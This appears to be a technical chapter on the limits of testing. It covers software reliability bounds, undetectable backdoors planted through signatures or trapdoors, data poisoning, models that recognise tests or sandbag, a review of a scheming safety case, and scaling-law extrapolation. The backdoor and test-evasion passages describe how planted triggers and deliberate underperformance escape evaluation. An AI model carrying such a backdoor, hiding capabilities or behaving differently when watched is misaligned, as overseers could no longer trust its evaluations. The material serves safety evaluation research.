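For a tester who starts with no relevant knowledge, setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours without failure. The system therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the tester must first observe a billion.

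With a = 1, prior knowledge counts as b additional hours of running without a failure. If the tester wants an even chance of a million more hours without a failure but can test for only 1,000, b must be 999,000. The test then supplies only 0.1% of the million failure-free hours required, and prior knowledge supplies the rest.

Such strong prior knowledge is hard to justify. It could come from the track record of the method used to develop the system. If a tester starts with no knowledge of a method and it has succeeded in all of n projects, the probability that it succeeds in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in 12. Formal proofs can provide stronger evidence, but a proof may contain a mistake or rely on a wrong description of the system's surroundings.

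In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that evidence from proofs and good practice supports a probability that the software is perfect, rather than any particular failure rate. The difference matters for systems used over a long time. If a proof makes it 99.9% certain that a program has no faults, the chance that a fault ever makes it fail is at most 0.1%, however often people use it. By contrast, a program that fails on average once in a million uses will almost certainly fail within 10 million.

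Littlewood and Strigini argue that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. They reject some readers' conclusion from the 1993 paper that nobody can demonstrate a rate below 10^−4 or 10^−5. Designers can also require less of the software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry in the early 1990s assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that required greater reliability needed separate safety mechanisms.

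### Contexts that tests rarely reach

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies models that behave unsafely only in a context that is rare in testing but common in deployment. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow but whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

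A trigger is an input on which the model behaves unsafely. Triggers make up at most a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of deployment inputs. L is the model's average loss on triggers minus its average loss on other inputs. L is 1 if the model always fails on triggers and never on other inputs.

Suppose ε is one in 100,000, δ is one half and L is 1. A tester who runs 10,000 random tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no trigger. The results then match a safe model's, so the tester must give both models the same estimate. The true failure rate in deployment is 0% for the safe model and at least 50% for the other, so the estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points for one of them. Averaged over all possible test runs, including those in which a trigger appears, the error for one of the two models is at least 22 points.

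For m random tests, this argument gives a minimum error of (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m. Srivastava's theorem has δL/4 in place of δL/2 because his proof is looser. When mε is at most 1/6, his bound is at least 5δL/24.

An adaptive tester chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. Srivastava makes each input a trigger at random with probability ε, so no choice of query is better than any other. After m queries, the tester has found a trigger with probability at most mε. The resulting lower bound on the error is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is at least 7εL/32 when mε is at most 1/8. In the example, this bound is only about two in a million. Triggers chosen at random are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing, so a tester who reported a failure rate of zero would be almost right.

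Triggers can be common in deployment but impossible for an adaptive tester to find only if someone keeps a secret from the tester. Srivastava uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, and it is a trigger if the function turns the second part into the first. Random inputs are almost never triggers, but someone who knows the trapdoor can make every deployment input a trigger.

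His proof assumes that the tester cannot compute the function even in the easy direction. Under that assumption, a random 128-bit password would work just as well. A tester who made a billion guesses a second for a century would have about a 10^−20 chance of finding it. This argument does not depend on any theory of hard problems, but anyone who could read the model's code might find the password.

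### What an internal probe has to know

Srivastava also considers a probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal activations to detect triggers. Suppose it flags 90% of inputs that contain a trigger and 10% of those that don't. If 10% of deployment inputs contain triggers, the probe flags 18% of all inputs, and half of those are false alarms. Subtracting the 10% false alarm rate from 18% and dividing by 0.8 (the difference between 90% and 10%) recovers the true trigger rate of 10%.

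To make this correction, a tester must know the probe's error rates precisely. If only one input in 1,000 is a trigger and the false alarm rate is really 11%, the same calculation gives 1.3% instead of the true 0.1%. Measuring how often the probe detects triggers also requires examples of triggers, so a tester who has never seen one cannot measure it.

According to the theorem, a tester can estimate the deployment failure rate to within e, except with probability η, from

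18·ln(12/η)/(γ²e²)

samples each from deployment and evaluation, where γ is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. For the probe above, with e and η both 5%, this is about 62,000 of each. But the black-box testers in the other theorems had no deployment samples. If they had some and could judge the outputs, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 740 would be enough without any probe.

The proof also has an error in the step that estimates the loss on triggers and on other inputs. Suppose the model in this example always fails on triggers and never on other inputs, so its true failure rate is 10%. Srivastava's formula gives 1.2%, however many samples the tester collects. Probes may still help find triggers, but this theorem does not establish how many samples they need.

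### Planted behaviour that efficient tests cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application. The key can remain effective even if other people see it in use.

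Their construction relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The altered model gives the same answers as the original unless the input carries a valid signature. Finding an input on which the two models differ therefore requires forging a signature, which no efficient test can feasibly do if the scheme is secure. This holds for adaptive tests too, and seeing some signed inputs does not help anyone create new ones. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one-way functions are enough for undetectability in the black-box setting.

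The results for testers who can read the weights are narrower. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Assuming certain mathematical problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even when given the weights and the training data. Later researchers extended this to a wider class of networks by scrambling the program, but their method is far too inefficient to use in practice.

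These results also limit certification. If someone can plant such a backdoor in a model that is robust to small changes, no efficient method can distinguish the robust model from one that a small change to any input can fool. A verifier with unlimited time could still tell them apart.

Attackers who can only add examples to the training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels of those examples. The attacker can install such a backdoor only if the model can learn the rule in training, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training.

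Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the key was a single secret position, and both stayed at chance when the key made the rule computationally hard to learn. But the defender needs examples of triggers, so the result does not help a tester who is unaware that a backdoor exists.

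### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the defender knows how much the attacker changes inputs, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a defender can remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it if the correct answers have a suitable structure. The approach draws on an older idea, random self-reducibility. Suppose, for example, that the correct answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the numbers in a list x, calculated modulo a prime. Then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every list r. Instead of giving the model x, the defender picks r at random, gives the model x + r and r separately, and subtracts the second answer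 from the first.

Each of the two lists is uniformly random on its own, so an attacker who chose x has no control over either. If the model is wrong on at most 1% of random lists, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if x is a trigger. Repeating this with new random lists and taking the most common result makes an error as unlikely as desired. The tester can establish the 1% limit with 95% confidence if the model answers 300 random lists correctly. A finite test thus supports a guarantee for every input, but only because the answers satisfy the identity, and nobody has such an identity for deciding who should receive a loan.

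### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Most rare failures are accidental and may be partly predictable. Language models sample their words at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an output shows a particular behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest in a much larger one.

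Each query has some probability of producing the behaviour. Let Q(n) be the value that this probability exceeds for only one query in n. The method assumes that for large n, −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n. Suppose it is 10 at n = 100 and 5 at n = 1,000. It then halves with every further factor of ten, to 2.5 at n = 10,000 and 1.25 at n = 100,000. These four values correspond to probabilities of 0.005%, 0.7%, 8% and 29%. A tester who tried 1,000 queries and found none with a probability much above 1% would therefore predict that the worst of 100,000 queries produces the behaviour more than a quarter of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest values in the sample.

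They tested this on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most forecasts concerned the probability of one specific answer or keyword, which is cheap to calculate. They compared their method with fitting a log-normal distribution to the whole sample. The average errors, measured in powers of ten, were:

| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Log-normal |
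|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind of error, and the log-normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

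The last row of the table matters because small risks add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use fewer samples to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single query. They adjust the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample its answers, and weight each answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original's probability of giving a harmful answer is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. In 500 samples, the unsafe version produces about 100 harmful answers,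 while the original would produce none 95% of the time. The method can badly underestimate the risk if the original gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives.

Both methods go beyond the 3/n rule by using more information than passes and failures. The forecast by Jones and colleagues also requires the tail to keep its shape and the deployment queries to come from the same distribution as the test queries. Their experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the evaluation, far short of billions of queries. The forecast would fail for a model that behaves differently when given a secret password, because queries without the password would provide no evidence of that behavior.

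### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Real use is then the trigger in Srivastava's terms, with ε close to 0 and δ close to 1. The 3/n rule still bounds the failure rate on inputs that the model classifies as tests, but not in real use.

Tests can still catch a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, if it sometimes mistakes a test for real use. Suppose it always misbehaves when it believes that people are really using it. If it mistakes at least one test in 1,000 for real use, 3,000 tests will catch it at least 95% of the time. But if it misbehaves only once in every 10,000 uses it believes are real, and mistakes one test in 1,000 for real use, it will fail only one test in 10 million. The tester would then need about 30 million tests for the same chance of catching it.

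Capability tests face the same problem, because a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model without some dangerous ability fails a test for it 95% of the time, and a model with the ability fails 5% of the time if it tries. A failed test is then 19 times as likely if the model lacks the ability. But if half of the capable models would hide the ability by imitating an incapable model, a failed test is only 1.9 times as likely. Further tests cannot raise this ratio above 2, because half of the capable models would produce the same results as incapable ones.

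*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of comparison to Google DeepMind's published safety argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), because this would require both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation, and the model had done poorly on tests of these abilities.

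The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the abilities than if it had them. They answered in words rather than numbers because the necessary probabilities would be highly subjective and the tests were not independent. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. The tests also covered only the language model, which was one of 11 parts in the reviewers' description of a deployed system. The other parts included memory, tools and human oversight.

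Barrett and colleagues concluded that black-box behavioural tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for a deployment that could cause severe harm. They judged DeepMind's argument by the standard for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it to make one or intended it only as research.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by using real queries. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking elicitation probabilities after release, which could reveal a growing risk before the first failure. Neither approach would expose a model whose behaviour changes only after a future event, such as a certain date, because every sample of real use collected before then would look normal.

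## Extrapolating from small models to larger ones

Sampling and monitoring only work on models that already exist, but developers also make decisions about models they have not trained yet. A large training run costs too much to repeat with many settings, so developers experiment on small versions of an architecture and extrapolate. The family here is that architecture at every size, where size can mean the width of the layers, the number of layers (depth) or the total number of parameters.

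The cutoffs for token rings don't apply to neural networks, because they require every process to run the same program, while training gives a network of each size different weights. Most extrapolations from small networks to larger ones rely on a curve that researchers fit to measurements of the small ones, though some rely on a theorem about what happens as the width goes to infinity.

### The limit of infinite width

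A unit in a layer of width n adds up n terms. Suppose the terms are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sum has variance n, so its typical size is about 100 when n is 10,000. Multiplying the sum by 1/√n gives a variance of 1 at every width. Multiplying it by 1/n gives a variance of 1/n, so the result approaches 0 as the network gets wider.

*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain why a setting that works for a small network can be wrong for a large one. At width 100, multiplying a sum by 0.1 is the same as multiplying it by 1/√n, where n is the width. A developer who keeps 0.1 at width 10,000 gets sums ten times too large, because the correct factor, 1/√n, is now 0.01.

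Training needs similar rules. Consider a network with one hidden layer and no ReLU,

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + ... + uₙvₙ)·x.

Under the usual rules, each u starts with variance 1 and each v with variance 1/n, so the factor in front of x has variance 1 at every width. One training step with a learning rate of 1 changes each u to u + θv and each v to v + θu, where θ depends on the data. Multiplying out, the new factor is

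(1 + θ²)·Σuv + θ·Σu² + θ·Σv².

The sum of the squares u² is about n, so if θ is 0.1, the output after one step is about 10x at width 100 and about 1,000x at width 10,000.

The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, prevents this. Each v starts with variance 1/n² instead of 1/n, and the learning rate is n for the u's and 1/n for the v's. The second and third terms are then each about θ, and the first shrinks like 1/√n. After one step, the output is close to 0.2x at every large width. It typically differs from 0.2x by about 0.1x at width 100 and 0.01x at width 10,000.

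Greg Yang's Tensor Programs papers extend such calculations to a wide range of architectures. A tensor program is a list of steps that multiply vectors by random matrices or apply a fixed function to every entry of a vector. As the width grows, the entries behave more and more like independent draws from a distribution computable from the steps. Yang and Edward Hu used this theory to derive μP, which sets the initial weight variance and learning rate for each kind of layer.

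### Checking a few widths

An engineer can test whether a program follows these rules by training it for a few steps at several widths and recording the typical size of the numbers in each layer. In the example, the usual rules would give outputs of about 10x, 20x and 40x at widths 100, 200 and 400. Under μP, the average over many random starts would be about 0.2x at all three widths.

Suppose the size of these numbers is proportional to n^a, where n is the network's width and a is a multiple of 1/2. Quadrupling the width then multiplies the size by 1/2, 1, 2 or 4 when a is −1/2, 0, 1/2 or 1, and even a noisy measurement can distinguish these factors. Under that test hypothesis, two widths are enough to find a. The check would still miss a kernel that fails only in layers wider than any tested, or an instability that begins after the first few steps.

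The best learning rate for a simple image classifier changed by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 under the usual rules, but stayed nearly the same under μP. *Tensor Programs V* also reports using μP to tune a model with 40 million parameters and copy the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much computation as training it.

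A limit theorem alone proves nothing about any particular width. It guarantees that for every margin there is some width N beyond which the deviation from the limit stays within that margin, but it doesn't give N. For example, a network's deviation could be 1 up to a width of a trillion and 1/√n at every width n after that. The theorem would be true of this network because the deviation converges to zero, but tests at widths up to 8,192 would show no improvement.

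Finding N requires a convergence rate, including its constants. In the example, the rate guarantees that at any width above about 41,000, the output after one step is within 0.01x of its limit with at least 95% probability. The derivation of μP concerns a limit and gives no such figure for real training, which takes many thousands of steps. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) say existing theory does not adequately explain why μP transfers learning rates as well as it does.

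### Where settings transfer

The derivation assumes that the number of training steps and the amount of data stay fixed as the width grows, but developers usually train larger models for longer on more data. It also assumes that changes to the weights line up fully with the activations they act on, which never quite happens.

Kalra and Barkeshli studied why the method works anyway. They trained transformers at widths from 128 to 2,048, with up to about a billion parameters, and tried all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and the usual rules. Nearly all the benefit came from keeping the embedding layer's learning rate from shrinking as the network widens. In a network of width n, a hidden unit adds n terms, so its learning rate has to fall in proportion to 1/n, but the embedding layer only looks up a list of numbers for each token and has no sum to control. With this one change,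 the usual rules transferred learning rates as well as μP did.

Transfer from smaller to larger networks became less reliable when Kalra and Barkeshli trained on 20 tokens per parameter and used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without weight decay, a small error in the learning rate mattered less as width increased, for most of their networks. With stronger weight decay, this benefit of width almost disappeared. They ran each setting only once, on a single dataset and at a fixed depth.

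*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research that found that transfer works mainly early in training and that longer runs need adjustments to weight decay.

Extrapolating to deeper networks is harder than extrapolating to wider ones. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned the learning rate on an image classifier with 12 layers and a width of 128, then used the same rate for larger networks and a larger dataset. The rate worked across widths at the original depth but not for a much deeper network, which fitted even its training data less well than networks trained by other methods.

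Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, derived a rule for adjusting the learning rate to a network's depth. The learning rate falls in proportion to depth^(−3/2), so a network four times as deep needs one eighth of the rate. Their experiments on several architectures supported the rule. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) compared two other rules using the Muon-AdamW optimiser. Only one kept the best learning rate roughly constant across depths.

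All this evidence is about how well training goes. Even if a learning rate transfers perfectly to a larger model, we can't infer from that what the larger model will do once it is trained.

### Fitting a scaling law

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. The most common form is

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ,

where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of data, and the other five letters are constants. The constant ε is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset become. Researchers fit a law in four steps:

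1. Choose several small sizes and amounts of data.
2. Train many models at each size with different settings, and keep the lowest loss.
3. Choose the constants that bring the formula closest to these losses.
4. Compare its predictions with the losses of larger models that played no part in the fit.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. No law was visible with 4 configurations per size. The law was clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. Small models are especially hard to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

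Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the squared error of the predictions by 98%, but the largest test model was only eight times the size of the largest model used in the fit.

### Curves that agree on small models

Suppose a developer has measured the loss at five sizes, from 4 to 64 million parameters. Let m be the number of parameters divided by 4 million, and consider three curves:

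- A = 2 + m^(−0.2)
- B = 1.5 + 1.49·m^(−0.12)
- C = A + 0.1·ReLU(log₂ m − 4)

| Parameters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 3.00 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| 8 million | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| 16 million | 2.76 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| 32 million | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| 64 million | 2.57 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 4 billion | 2.25 | 2.15 | 2.85 |
| 400 billion | 2.10 | 1.87 | 3.36 |

Curve C is identical to A up to 64 million parameters, and then the loss starts to rise. However precise the five measurements are, they cannot rule out C without an assumption about the shape of the curve.

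Curves A and B both have the form a + b·m^(−c). Two different curves of this form agree at no more than two sizes, so three exact measurements would identify the right one, just as d + 1 points identify a polynomial of degree d. But if chance differences between training runs can change the loss by 0.01, the five measurements cannot distinguish A from B. A developer who believes B would expect a loss of 2.15 at 4 billion parameters, whereas if A is correct, reaching that loss takes about 52 billion.

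A good fit on small models is evidence for a prediction about larger ones, but it does not certify that prediction. The test hypothesis is that the same formula continues to hold as models grow, and each larger model that fits the formula supports this hypothesis only up to that model's size.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They fitted several laws independently, each to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The laws agreed well near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because the fitted value of the irreducible loss varied widely between them.

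The assumptions used to fit a scaling law can affect which design a developer chooses. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that rescale their activations before each sublayer (pre-norm) with ones that do so afterwards (post-norm). Pre-norm did better over the tested sizes, up to 134 million parameters. They then extrapolated to larger models by fitting a scaling law to each design. When the two laws could have different irreducible losses (the loss that remains however large the model gets), post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some larger size. When both laws had to share one irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. They recommended pre-norm, partly because post-norm models were harder to tune, and advised against choosing a design by its extrapolated loss alone.

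### From loss to task scores

A lower loss does not always mean better scores on the downstream tasks users care about, such as answering questions or writing programs. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose suddenly.

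Even a clear trend may depend on details of the experiment. On CoQA, a question-answering task, models trained on the RedPajama dataset did better than models trained on the C4 dataset that had the same loss on C4 text. The order reversed when researchers compared models with the same loss on program code. On another task, CommonsenseQA, one study found a clean trend while another found scores that rose and fell. The two studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices.

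Trends can also reverse at sizes nobody has tested yet. In 2023, Jason Wei and colleagues revisited 11 tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. They tested models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much computation as those in the original comparison. On six of the tasks, scores fell up to a certain size and then rose again, so extrapolating the earlier decline would have given wrong predictions for all six.

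Comparisons are more reliable when the training data stay the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, pre-norm and post-norm models with equal loss had similar scores on several tasks that even small models can partly do. When equal loss means similar scores, a developer who only wants to know which of two designs is better can compare losses without predicting scores. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 demonstration that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on downstream tasks.

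Averaging over tasks also helps. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared batch sizes (the number of examples per training step) for models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters, using one task's score and an average over eight tasks. The scores were much noisier than the loss, but where they showed a clear best batch size, it was close to 64 for all three models, in agreement with the loss. Choosing a batch size this way is much easier than predicting the larger model's score on any one task.

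### Behaviours absent from small models

Safety claims often concern something a model does not do. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a small model gets each step right half of the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes the attack about once in a million attempts, so the ability would almost certainly look absent in 10,000 tests. A larger model that gets each step right 95% of the time, less than twice the small model's rate, completes the attack in 36% of attempts.

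In this case, a tester could have predicted the danger by measuring single steps, since the small model's 50% success rate at each step is easy to detect. But the tester would need to know which steps matter and how success at them will grow with size. A larger model might also reach the same result in a different way.

Harmful tendencies can grow with size too. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. In one series of models, the version with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than the one with 125 million, because larger models had learned to imitate the misconceptions better. Someone who tested only the smallest model would have overestimated how truthful the largest was. These models were trained only to predict text, and further training can change the result.

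Capabilities that developers consider dangerous have also appeared in later models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical levels of dangerous capability, and stated in April 2025 that the company had no model at the Critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first such model, Astra. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This shows that a developer could not have relied on the earlier models' results to rule out the capability in their successor. It is not a controlled test of scaling, because successive models differ in their data and training methods as well as in size.

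### When developers test again

Developers cannot repeat every evaluation after every small change, so they set policies for when earlier results still count. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to new and changed deployments that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks at that level. These deployments include every frontier model the company plans to release, minor updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights.

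If a model has not reached the High level, versions that OpenAI makes from it by fine-tuning, distillation (training one model to imitate another) or quantisation ordinarily need no extra safety measures. They do if there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This rule relies on a reasonable hypothesis about what the new version can do, but it does not cover how the version tends to behave. Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to deceive users without making it more capable.

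Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses capability to decide when a new risk analysis is required. The company must publish one when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It also publishes a report on all its public models every three to six months, and may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

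Under these rules, a developer has to measure capability in some way before deciding whether to run the full evaluation, and a weak preliminary test might miss the change that makes the full one necessary. OpenAI treats the result of any single capability test as a lower bound, since better prompts or tools may later improve the same model's performance.

Anthropic once tried to build a sixfold "scaling buffer" into its policy so that a passed evaluation would remain valid as models grew. In 2024, it acknowledged that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques, and that it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. By February 2026, it reported that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research,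 and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, even if it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar precaution. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence, because it could not rule out the possibility. When it accepts a model's risks, it also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification.
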